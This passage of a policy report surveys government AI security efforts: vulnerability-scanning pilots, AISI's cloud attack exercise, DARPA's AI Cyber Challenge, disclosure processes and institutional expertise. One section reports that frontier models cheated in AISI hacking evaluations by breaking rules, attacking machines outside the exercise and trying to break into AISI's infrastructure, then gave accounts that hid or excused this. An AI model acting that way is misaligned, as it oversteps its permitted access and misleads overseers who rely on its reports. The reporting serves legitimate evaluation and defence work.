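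The extension has a budget of £24 million, more than 1,800 times what the first pilot spent on tokens. It covers many more systems and aims to speed up both finding and fixing flaws, especially in higher-risk systems that support essential services. Still, a difference that large suggests the government does not expect tokens to be the main cost.

Some experts say occasional scans cannot keep up with attackers who search around the clock, according to Sina's *英国政府用AI对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出1300多个安全漏洞* (2026), a Chinese summary of The i Paper's article. Their concern is reasonable, because every update to a program can introduce new mistakes and every new model may find old ones that its predecessor missed. The reusable Skills are a partial answer, since a department could run them whenever its code changes. In late November a cyber-attack that may have involved AI tools forced officials to take systems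 at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Nothing published so far connects that attack to a flaw the scans found or missed.

### AISI attacks its own cloud

In a smaller, two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (unsafe settings) in the cloud platform where its researchers work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the test, which staff ran on a separate copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data or users. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal their credentials.

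The staff compared three methods:

- **Reading the source code.** A commercial coding agent reviewed the repository as a security expert would. This took the least effort to start.
- **Automated probing.** An agent built with Inspect, AISI's test software, tried to break out of its permissions in the running system.
- **Probing with a human.** A security researcher directed the model, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

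Reading the code produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but these were also the least reliable. An experienced engineer found that many described problems that were less serious than the model's rating or that nobody could exploit. Some described deliberate design choices. Sorting the reports required the engineers who knew the platform best, so the method that seemed to need the fewest resources at the start took the most human time.

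Both kinds of probing found a serious flaw that no one had noticed. An ordinary user could chain five steps to take over other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the flaw for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

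Every model in AISI's exercise found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones combined several flaws into a working attack. This qualifies GC3's view that the choice of model matters little. A department with a limited budget could use a cheaper model for routine code review and keep the best one for probing systems that hold sensitive data.

The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI knows more about AI attacks than almost any other public body, so an ordinary office with only basic alerts is unlikely to notice such an agent.

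### Models that take shortcuts

In July 2026 news outlets reported that AI models had cheated in British government tests. The official source, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, covers the institute's own tests of hacking ability, not the departments' hackathons. In the institute's tests, a model has to find a hidden flag without leaving a defined area or breaking certain rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model left the area or broke a rule to take a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it seemed to intend deception.

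All five models cheated in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. The models searched the web for solutions, probed the test software for the answer, or attacked machines outside the exercise. These rates are minimums, because another AI model monitored the runs and may have missed some cases. More capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more often.

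One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alarm but did no damage.

When a department scans its own code, there is no hidden flag to check the answer against, so a model can report a convincing weakness that does not exist. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw before anyone spends time on a repair. A scanning agent may also access systems that the department never meant it to touch, so its permissions must block that access. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for either precaution. In AISI's tests, the models' accounts did not reliably disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut.

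### Why fixing is slower than finding

Until recently, finding software flaws was the slow part of fixing them. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024. Reported totals stayed below 100 through most of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500 after its release in February 2026. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that "vulnerability discovery has stopped being the constraint". The limits are now how many reports people can check, how much work software maintainers can take on, and how many patches organisations can install.

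Fixing a reported flaw takes several steps. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, find out who is responsible for the code, and judge how much harm the flaw could do in the affected service. A developer then writes a patch, and colleagues test that it works without breaking anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch, which for a hospital or a benefits system may mean waiting for a night when it can switch the service off. AI helps a great deal with reproducing flaws and writing patches, but much less with finding the owner of a forgotten program or agreeing when to interrupt a service.

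GC3 reached the same conclusion from its own pilot. Its agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Poorly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant code, and weak filtering left more checking to security teams that were already stretched. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a week, and a new scanner delivers 400 in the first week and 50 in each week after that. The team would have 360 unchecked reports after the first week and about 870 after a year. A scanner that found more possible flaws would lengthen the queue unless it also removed more of the false reports.

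Volunteers who maintain free software have had this problem for longer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data transfer program built into billions of devices, ended the project's payments for bug reports in January 2026 because of a flood of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. A few months earlier he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to send him a long list of real mistakes, about 50 of which led to fixes. The difference was that a competent person had read the output before sending it. NIST, the US government agency that analyses publicly reported flaws for the National Vulnerability Database, also fell behind in February 2024, well before the current models appeared, and thousands of entries piled up.

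The NCSC expects everyone to come under pressure to fix software flaws. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* blames "technical debt", the repairs that organisations have put off for years in favour of new features or short-term savings. Skilled people with AI can now exploit that debt "at scale and at pace", so the NCSC tells organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will address decades of it.

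A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw from what changed. AI makes this comparison faster. Releasing a patch therefore protects organisations that install it at once, but increases the risk to those that wait a month, since attackers can now find the flaw in the software they are still running.

Many public bodies will be slow to fix flaws. POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, reported that 28 per cent of public-sector IT in Britain was legacy technology in 2024. Such systems are hard to update, and sometimes the maker no longer produces patches for them. If an AI model finds a flaw in one, the public body may have to disconnect the system or put extra barriers around it, and replacing it can take years.

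Better organisation helps. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Narayan told an audience in October that a central monitoring service for government systems had helped to cut the time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. As a minister, Narayan had an interest in reporting a good figure, and "helped" leaves room for other causes. But if the figure is roughly right, tracking known weaknesses and pressing their owners to act has reduced the government's exposure at least as much as any new scanner. Eight days is still a long time if an attacker can exploit a weakness within hours.

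### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The American government tried to automate the repairs as well. In August 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it with access to their models and other resources.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. A competing system received the code and had to produce an input that triggered the flaw, for example by crashing the program. It could earn more points by writing a patch that stopped the crash and left normal functions intact. Scores also depended on speed and accuracy, so a team could not win by submitting thousands of guesses. Most systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program millions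 of odd inputs to see which ones break it.

This design removes much of the triage problem. If a report includes an input that crashes the program, it is hard to dispute, and a maintainer can confirm it in minutes. But the method does not suit every flaw. The unsafe GitHub script in the British pilot, for example, would not have crashed, because it worked as its author had written it.

At the semi-final in August 2024, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. A year later, DARPA announced that the seven finalists had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 in the final, in 54 million lines of code. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and each task cost $152. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

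DARPA's $152 and Britain's £32 are not directly comparable. DARPA's figure is the cost per task, whether the system found a flaw, patched it or failed, and it includes computing as well as the use of language models. The British figure is the cost per finding, whether or not anyone could exploit it. DARPA's result gives better evidence about repair, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could test each patch, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of review.

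Forty-five minutes is also much shorter than eight days or 50 days, but the competition ended when a patch passed its tests. In a government office, a colleague then has to review the patch and someone has to find a time to install it.

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and four were available on the day of the results. DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that use the tools in critical infrastructure software. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, adapted its system, Buttercup, to run on an ordinary laptop. Models have improved so much since 2025 that the detection rates from that year are mainly of historical interest. The method of requiring a crash and a tested patch is more durable because it works with any model a user plugs in.

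### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

In *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, Satter reported in July 2026 that the US agency CISA was scanning government repositories with the model, citing three people familiar with the matter. But most of the software a country depends on doesn't belong to its government. A flaw in a widely used program can affect banks, hospitals and power companies at once, and several of them may find it in the same week using the same model.

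Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June, is supposed to scan software, confirm flaws and prioritise patches. Under that mandate, an AI company or an operator reports a possible flaw, and the clearinghouse checks whether it is real. It compares the flaw with other reports so that the software's maker does not receive duplicates. Then it decides how urgent the repair is, based on how many important systems run the program and how easily an attacker could reach them. The maker writes the patch, and the operators install it.

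A shared body has advantages in the middle of this route. A small water company cannot tell which of 200 patches to install first, while an office that sees reports from the whole economy has a much better idea. However, the Treasury's experience is in finance, and confirming flaws in an operating system or a hospital device needs people with quite different skills. CISA has coordinated the disclosure of flaws for years, so the new body also has to avoid asking companies to report everything twice.

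Gold Eagle has little control over the last steps, when maintainers write a fix and operators install it. Many of the most widely used programs depend on a few unpaid volunteers, and a government list of priorities does not give them more time. Money for maintainers might, so Kertai and Castro's proposal of $500 million in matching credits addressed the problem more directly than the order did. The time between a confirmed report and the day when most operators have installed the fix would therefore be a better measure of Gold Eagle's success than the number of flaws it handles.

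A clearinghouse also holds a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws in software the country depends on. Foreign intelligence services would want that list, and the government's own intelligence agencies might too.

### To disclose a flaw or to keep it

A British department that finds a flaw in its own code has every reason to fix it, but the decision is harder when an intelligence agency finds one in someone else's product. If the agency tells the maker, everybody gets a patch. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to break into the computers of terrorists or foreign governments, but its own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

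EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows, is the best-known example of what can go wrong when a government keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft only when it feared the method had been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the method in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt hospitals across England. The damage came from slow patching as well as secrecy, since the patch had been available for two months.

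The United States makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. It works in steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw which is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. The secretariat informs the other members, which include the CIA, the Pentagon and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. They have five working days to say whether they agree with the agency's recommendation.
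3. If they disagree, the agencies look for a compromise, and failing that a review board votes.
4. When the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, if possible within seven working days. When it chooses secrecy, it looks at the case again every year.

The members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement. The charter has exceptions, including for flaws that a foreign partner or contractor supplied on condition of secrecy. Critics consider these exceptions a serious gap because an agency can buy a flaw under an agreement that forbids disclosure.

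Britain's process is similar but mostly takes place within GCHQ, which described it publicly in November 2018. GCHQ starts by assuming that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A technical panel considers each flaw, and if its members want to keep it secret, the case goes to a board normally chaired by someone from the NCSC. Difficult cases can go to the head of the NCSC and ultimately to the foreign secretary. The NCSC's role gives defenders strong influence over the decision, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the agency that would use the flaw.

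China gives companies much less choice. Under rules from 2021, makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in their Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares the companies' reports with bodies that work with Chinese intelligence. Chinese agencies can therefore learn of a flaw before a patch exists.

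AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws because it makes it more likely that somebody else will find them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw that an agency keeps secret for five years has a 25 per cent chance of becoming known to others. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data in *Taking Stock* (2017) and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. Both estimates come from a time when people did the searching. If thousands of users point similar models at the same program and the rate rises to 30 per cent, the five-year chance is 83 per cent. An agency that keeps a flaw secret would then have much less time to use it and would take a much larger risk.

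The number of flaws is also a problem. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the first official American figures, which show that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 financial year. It has not published how many it kept secret. A board of senior officials can discuss a few dozen cases a year with some care, but it could hardly do the same for the hundreds that a single model can now find in a month.

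The American charter may already offer a way around this. It exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for rapid disclosure, which is how CISA has handled the reports it receives. If the same exemption covers reports to Gold Eagle, they would go straight to the software's maker, and the intelligence agencies would have no vote. Companies have a strong interest in a clear public commitment on this point. An AI developer that suspected the government of holding back its reports for espionage could send them directly to the maker instead.

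## What existing expertise can a country build on?

Most of the public bodies that do AI security work are much older than the field. NIST dates from 1901, GCHQ from 1919, and the American nuclear weapons laboratories from the 1940s and early 1950s. Each already had staff with some of the necessary skills, such as tracing intruders, handling secrets or writing precise technical requirements, but none had staff with all of them.

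| Who holds the expertise | What they know | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence and cyber agencies | How real attackers work, and how to respond to a break-in | People who understand how AI models learn; freedom to publish |
| National laboratories | Weapons science, supercomputing, classified experiments | Frontier models of their own |
| Standards institutes | How to measure things and write requirements that companies accept | Intelligence about attackers; powers to enforce |
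| Universities | New methods of attack and defence | Security clearance, computing power, unreleased models |
| Security firms | Current break-in techniques and customers' real networks | Independence from the products they sell |

These gaps are why the bodies borrow from each other so often. CAISI built its hijacking tests on a Swiss university's benchmark, and AISI hired a security firm to help build its hardest cyber range. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) observed that much of the critical expertise now sits in universities, start-ups and AI companies rather than in traditional government laboratories. The memo, written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, and in return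 would get government-funded researchers working on their problems and the right to sell what the research produced.

### What GCHQ and the NCSC contribute

Britain's main source of existing expertise is GCHQ. Its intelligence staff see attackers' methods from the inside, and its defensive arm, the NCSC, helps the victims. According to its 2025 annual review, the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August, up from 89 the year before. A team with that much experience knows which machines to disconnect first and how to preserve the evidence.

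It is unclear how far this experience will apply to AI agents. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments plan for. It added that this would require "new expertise and capabilities".

If an AI agent with access to a hospital's booking system started copying patient records to an outside server, the NCSC's specialists would know how to cut the connection and find out where the records went. They would be less likely to know whether the model was following a hostile instruction or had misunderstood its task, or whether every other hospital using the model had the same problem. AISI's staff study such questions, but they have much less experience of working in a hospital during an emergency.

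The government is also spreading this expertise beyond London and Cheltenham. The NCSC is to expand in Manchester, although ministers did not say how much money the expansion would receive, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

In November 2024 the British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership that connects the intelligence agencies with universities and companies. It covers threats "to and from AI", so it includes both meanings of AI security. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the partners divide the work roughly as follows:

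- The University of Oxford contributes researchers from five departments and its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, who study subjects such as supply chain risk and national preparedness.
- Queen's University Belfast, which has a long-established centre for secure information technology, develops and demonstrates AI-based security products with companies.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, does research for national security and commissions more from other universities.
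- Plexal, an innovation company in east London, brings in start-ups, large firms and investors.

The government bodies Plexal lists are GCHQ, the NCSC, the defence laboratory Dstl, AISI and two ministries. They can tell researchers which problems matter in practice, something an academic without security clearance has little chance of finding out alone.

LASR's calls for proposals describe its work better than its mission statement does. In January 2026 it invited work on the security of agents and of AI infrastructure, and in March on AI supply chains. A British company that builds a product on a downloaded model depends on whoever trained the model, whoever modified it and the developers of perhaps a hundred software packages. Large AI developers have teams to check some of this, but a small company usually has none. A tool that checked these components could help far more organisations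 than another test of a frontier model.

The LASR partnership began with £8.2 million of public money. UKAuthority's *Government sets up laboratory for AI security research* describes the funding as "catalytic", meaning the government pays first and invites industry to add more. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, has since joined GCHQ and the NCSC to work on research and demonstration projects in north-west England, according to LASR. AISI's funding increase in October 2026 was £120 million, almost 15 times LASR's initial budget.

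When LASR started, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. The two overlap somewhat, but AISI mostly tests models from the largest developers, whereas LASR funds research on systems that ordinary organisations use and tries to turn that research into products. LASR has selected start-ups and run research calls, but its success is harder to judge because it has published little evidence that a particular tool made anyone more secure.

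### The Turing Institute's Offensive Security Unit

Within LASR, the Alan Turing Institute is building an Offensive Security Unit to design and test new attack techniques that use AI. It advertised for the unit's leader in May 2026, arguing that defenders cannot prepare for future attacks they do not understand. The unit is to work under the institute's director for defence and national security and in close contact with government.

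The Alan Turing Institute's June job advertisement, *Senior Offensive Security Engineer*, describes a team that will study how AI changes the work of finding flaws, chaining several into one attack, and automating the whole process. An engineer turns an idea into a working prototype, builds a realistic network to test it on, and runs a controlled experiment to measure whether the AI made a difference. The results go to government partners as reports, demonstrations and briefings.

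AISI gives a model a target and measures how far it gets, while the Turing unit asks what a clever attacker might build around the model. The unit's tools could reveal dangers that a standard test misses, and might later become part of such a test.

The unit wants people with a background in cyber security, and deep knowledge of machine learning is "welcome but not required". This is probably realistic, because few people have both, and someone experienced at breaking into systems can learn to use a model quickly. But candidates must also be eligible for Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material. The contracts last only two years and pay up to £85,000 for the leader, and a wait of several months for clearance would use up a good part of that time. The unit was still hiring in the summer of 2026, so it has only plans so far.

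### Is Britain strong in AI verification?

The Cabinet Office wrote in October that Britain also has "world leading expertise" in AI verification and some of the field's leading organisations. Verification means checking claims about how somebody built, tested or used an AI system. It would matter most if countries agreed to limit AI development, because each would want proof that the others were keeping to the agreement.

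*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, gives examples of claims an inspector might want to check. A data centre's owner might say that its chips only run finished models and do not train new ones, or that the model running there is the one that passed a safety test. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips. Devices on the network cables copy the data going in and out, and a computer the inspector trusts repeats some of the calculations. If the answers do not match, the owner may be running a different model from the one it declared.

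The inspector needs to recompute only a sample of the answers. If she checks a random 1 per cent and the owner has faked 300 answers, her chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. However, AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so the check must allow small differences, and a dishonest owner may try to hide fake answers within that margin. The method also cannot detect a second data centre that the inspector has not been told about.

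Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, including meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, were still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which addresses how to verify compliance when the two sides may not trust each other's chips, describes verification as a recently emerged field.

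The best evidence for the British claim is that the field is tiny. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time and that total spending had been less than £15 million. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton runs Amodo and says openly that he is promoting his own business, but his figures don't make the field look impressive. If they are right, a country can be a world leader in verification with a team of about 15 people.

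Britain has relevant strengths, including chip designers around Cambridge and cyber specialists at the NCSC who could test a verification system by attacking it. It also has experience with a similar problem. Milton recalls that around 1990, Britain staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Oxford researchers led one of the field's main studies, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), but their co-authors work at Stanford, Harvard and the Technion in Israel, among other places, which suggests that the expertise is international.

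Officials sometimes mention AI assurance, a much larger industry that includes ordinary audits and model tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put it at 12,500 British jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Most people in those jobs could not check compliance with a treaty. DSIT was still planning how to make even assurance a recognised profession when it published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

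Britain therefore has a promising position in verification but very little working capacity. The Cabinet Office promised details of its support "in the coming months", but HM Treasury's list of new AI security spending twelve days later had no separate item for verification.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The United States has more inherited expertise than any other country, and NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, relies heavily on experts who work in secret. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent. The agency's AI Security Center is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already helped defence contractors protect their networks from foreign states. The memorandum offers AI companies similar help. Besides the joint red-team exercises, the centre may help companies vet their employees, share intelligence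 about threats, improve the physical security of data centres, and do security research that no company could do alone.

A company can hardly check for itself whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Such screening is perhaps the clearest case of the NSA offering something that AI developers need and cannot buy.

The NSA in turn needs the companies' knowledge of models. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) mentions an arrangement under which cleared specialists from Anthropic work with the agency to evaluate and secure commercial models. The centre is also advising a joint NSA and Cyber Command effort on how to run such models safely on the most highly classified networks.

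The memorandum names the AI Security Center only once, for the partnerships with companies, and assigns two larger tasks to more senior officials. Small Wars Journal gives the centre a broader role, concluding that the memorandum makes it the hub of AI defence for the national security agencies.

One US effort is a strategy for military and intelligence AI that includes baseline security practices. The director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the NSA director write it together, in coordination with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. Another is a set of standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to check that a high-security system meets its requirements and still does after updates. The White House asked for these methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for publication only where appropriate, so hospitals and power companies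 may never see the government's best tests.

The memorandum does not mention NIST or its parent, the Commerce Department, and nobody has to consult NIST. NIST can still influence the result informally, and the NSA's centre already works with CAISI on evaluations.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after nuclear weapons and also have extensive expertise in chemical and biological weapons. According to Horizon, the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

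An AI company wants its model to help a student with reactor physics but refuse to help someone design a bomb. The facts it needs to draw that line exactly are secret, so Anthropic worked with the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, which gave it a list of warning signs that could be shared. Anthropic used the list to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Neither side could have built it alone. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, though this figure may be too favourable because prepared test questions are easier to sort than real users' messages.

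Under NSPM-11, the energy secretary's department joins the partnerships with AI companies and helps plan secure computing facilities, including the proposed AI test range. It is to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. It also helps set up exchanges through which agencies on separate classified networks can share data and models, so that agencies do not have to rebuild models that others have already adapted.

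The laboratories would be most useful if AI made biological weapons much easier to build, but policy in 2026 focused mainly on cyber security. Their advantage over the NSA or a good private firm is smaller for hacking, though Oak Ridge has had a centre for AI security research since 2023.

### Should an intelligence agency test AI models?

When the White House let the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models, OpenAI and others argued for a civilian tester instead. CAISI was the obvious candidate, although its standing had weakened. Both sides have good arguments, and they disagree mainly about four things.

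**Secrecy.** A realistic test may imitate an operation that a foreign intelligence service is currently running. Publishing the test would show that service what the Americans know, so the people who write and run it need clearances and secure computers. The NSA has both. Supporters of a civilian tester can reply that CAISI also evaluates models in classified settings, and that outsiders cannot catch the errors in a secret test.

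Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) break into well-defended networks professionally, and can tell whether a model's attack would work against a real opponent. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) know more about why a model fails a test, whether it has seen the answers in training, and how to get past its safeguards. The NSA's knowledge matters more for testing hacking ability, but the agency has no special advantage in biology.

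**Public trust.** The NSA collects the communications of foreigners and looks for flaws it can exploit, so a model that hacks well is both a danger and a valuable tool for the agency. It might be tempted to keep quiet about flaws it finds, as it did for years with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the civil liberties group EPIC, criticises NSPM-11 for replacing a Biden-era memorandum without keeping the earlier document's detailed framework of banned and high-risk uses.

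Companies' willingness to share their models depends partly on which agency tests them. A developer that gives an unreleased model to an intelligence agency may have to explain this to its customers in Berlin or Tokyo. Sharing it with a standards agency is much easier to defend. But the NSA can offer intelligence and vetting in return, which companies that fear Chinese spies want. Developers' preference for a civilian tester also deserves some suspicion, because a weaker body that depends on their goodwill is more comfortable for them to deal with.

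The history of encryption offers evidence for both sides. In the 1970s the NSA advised on changes to the Data Encryption Standard, which NIST's predecessor published. Many academics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 two of them published a powerful method of attack, and the design proved unusually good at resisting it. IBM's designers and the NSA had known about the method nearly 20 years before everybody else. But the agency had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force.

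In a later and worse case, NIST recommended a random number generator in 2006 that the NSA had promoted. Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, indicated that the NSA had built in a back door, and NIST dropped the generator the following year. The civilian agency's recommendation had given credibility to a generator it had not examined closely enough.

These cases suggest that a government should use the skill of an intelligence agency such as the NSA but have somebody else check its work. The agency could write the secret tests and run them with civilian staff present, while a civilian body deals with the companies, tests everything that does not need secrecy and publishes what it can. Britain does something like this with AISI and the NCSC. The United States tried it in November 2024, when the Commerce Department set up a taskforce on AI testing that included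 the NSA and the national laboratories. This arrangement would not satisfy everybody, because the civilian body still sees only what the intelligence agency decides to share. But it requires less trust in any single institution than either side's preferred solution.

### Singapore

Singapore has no frontier developer and far fewer specialists than Britain, so it has concentrated on testing the products that companies build with other people's models. It built on a regulator with close ties to business and a cyber security agency (CSA) founded in 2015.

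Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022. Companies use it to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. In 2023 the authority made the software open source and set up a foundation to develop it, with Google, Microsoft and IBM among the leading members. Project Moonshot, a tool for testing and red teaming language models, followed in 2024. In 2025 the foundation reported on a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations got test results, and the testing firms gained experience with real customers.

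The CSA published guidelines for securing AI systems in October 2024, along with a companion guide written with industry. A year later, it consulted on an addendum for AI agents. For research, the government named an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute instead of creating a new laboratory. It had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million.

This institute specialises in multilingual testing. In 2025 it led a joint exercise in which members of an international network of AI institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The institute's country has good reason to look for such weaknesses, which an American laboratory might easily miss, because people there switch between four official languages.

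### Japan

Japan built on its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 2004. A partner organisation, JPCERT/CC, coordinates fixes with software makers. Japan therefore had a working clearinghouse 22 years before President Trump ordered one, though neither organisation designed Japan's system for the number of reports that AI now produces.

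The government placed its AI Safety Institute inside the IPA in February 2024. Seven months later the institute published two guides. One lists ten things to examine in an AI system, including harmful output, privacy, security and data quality. The other describes how to run a red-team exercise, from planning the attacks to reporting the results and making improvements. The guides explain how to test but contain no test results for particular models, so they are closer to NIST's work than to AISI's.

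Japan was weak in intelligence about attackers. Its constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which long limited what the government could monitor. A law passed in May 2025 allows the authorities to analyse certain foreign internet traffic and disable servers used in serious attacks, with full operation planned for 2027. Japan is only now acquiring some of the powers that GCHQ and the NSA used to build their expertise.

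### What the two countries get from allies

Both countries get much of their knowledge from allies at little cost. They endorsed the guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC and CISA published in 2023, and they can use Inspect, AISI's test software, for free. NIST worked with each of them to map its AI risk framework to their own guidance, so a company that follows one can see what else the other requires. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like bodies in ten other countries, including Japan, and note that Britain often helped to set them up. Both countries also belong to the international network, where DSIT says Britain focuses on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

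They get much less access to secrets and to the newest models. LASR planned to work first with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and neither country is a member. Milton wrote in August that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but such an agreement does not guarantee early access.

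Even Britain's access to new models is insecure. In September the White House asked developers to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI got its access back only after 17 days. Two months earlier, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) had warned MPs to expect this kind of problem. Singapore's approach is less exposed to it, because a tester can examine a bank's chatbot after the model has gone on sale, but Singapore gets no early warning.

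## How can a government hire specialists whom AI companies also want?

A government benefits from early access to a model only if it employs people who can test it. Most people with these skills work for the companies that build the models, and those companies pay far more than any civil service.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, reports that staff below the senior leadership at AISI, the British institute, can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and AISI's maximum is less than a tenth of a $2 million offer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, put the packages of technical staff at the top companies at seven figures, with a few worth hundreds of millions of dollars.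 These figures describe the people whom companies want most. The gap is certainly smaller for an ordinary software engineer, but governments also need some of the people at the top of the market.

### Why ordinary public hiring fails

Civil services pay by grade so that people with similar responsibilities earn similar amounts and ministers cannot reward their friends. The grade usually depends on how many people and how much money an official manages, so an excellent researcher who manages nobody ends up on a fairly junior salary. The British government does pay well for senior roles. It advertised a salary of up to £163,000 for someone to champion and track the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). A similar salary is much harder to justify for a specialist in their twenties who is good at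 breaking language models.

Public hiring is also slow. AI specialists expect about a week between applying for a job and starting it, according to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service recruitment. Officials running a public competition have to advertise the post, sift the applications, assemble a panel and interview the candidates, and security checks add more time. Hiring at the European Union's AI Office took several months, and Transformer heard that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

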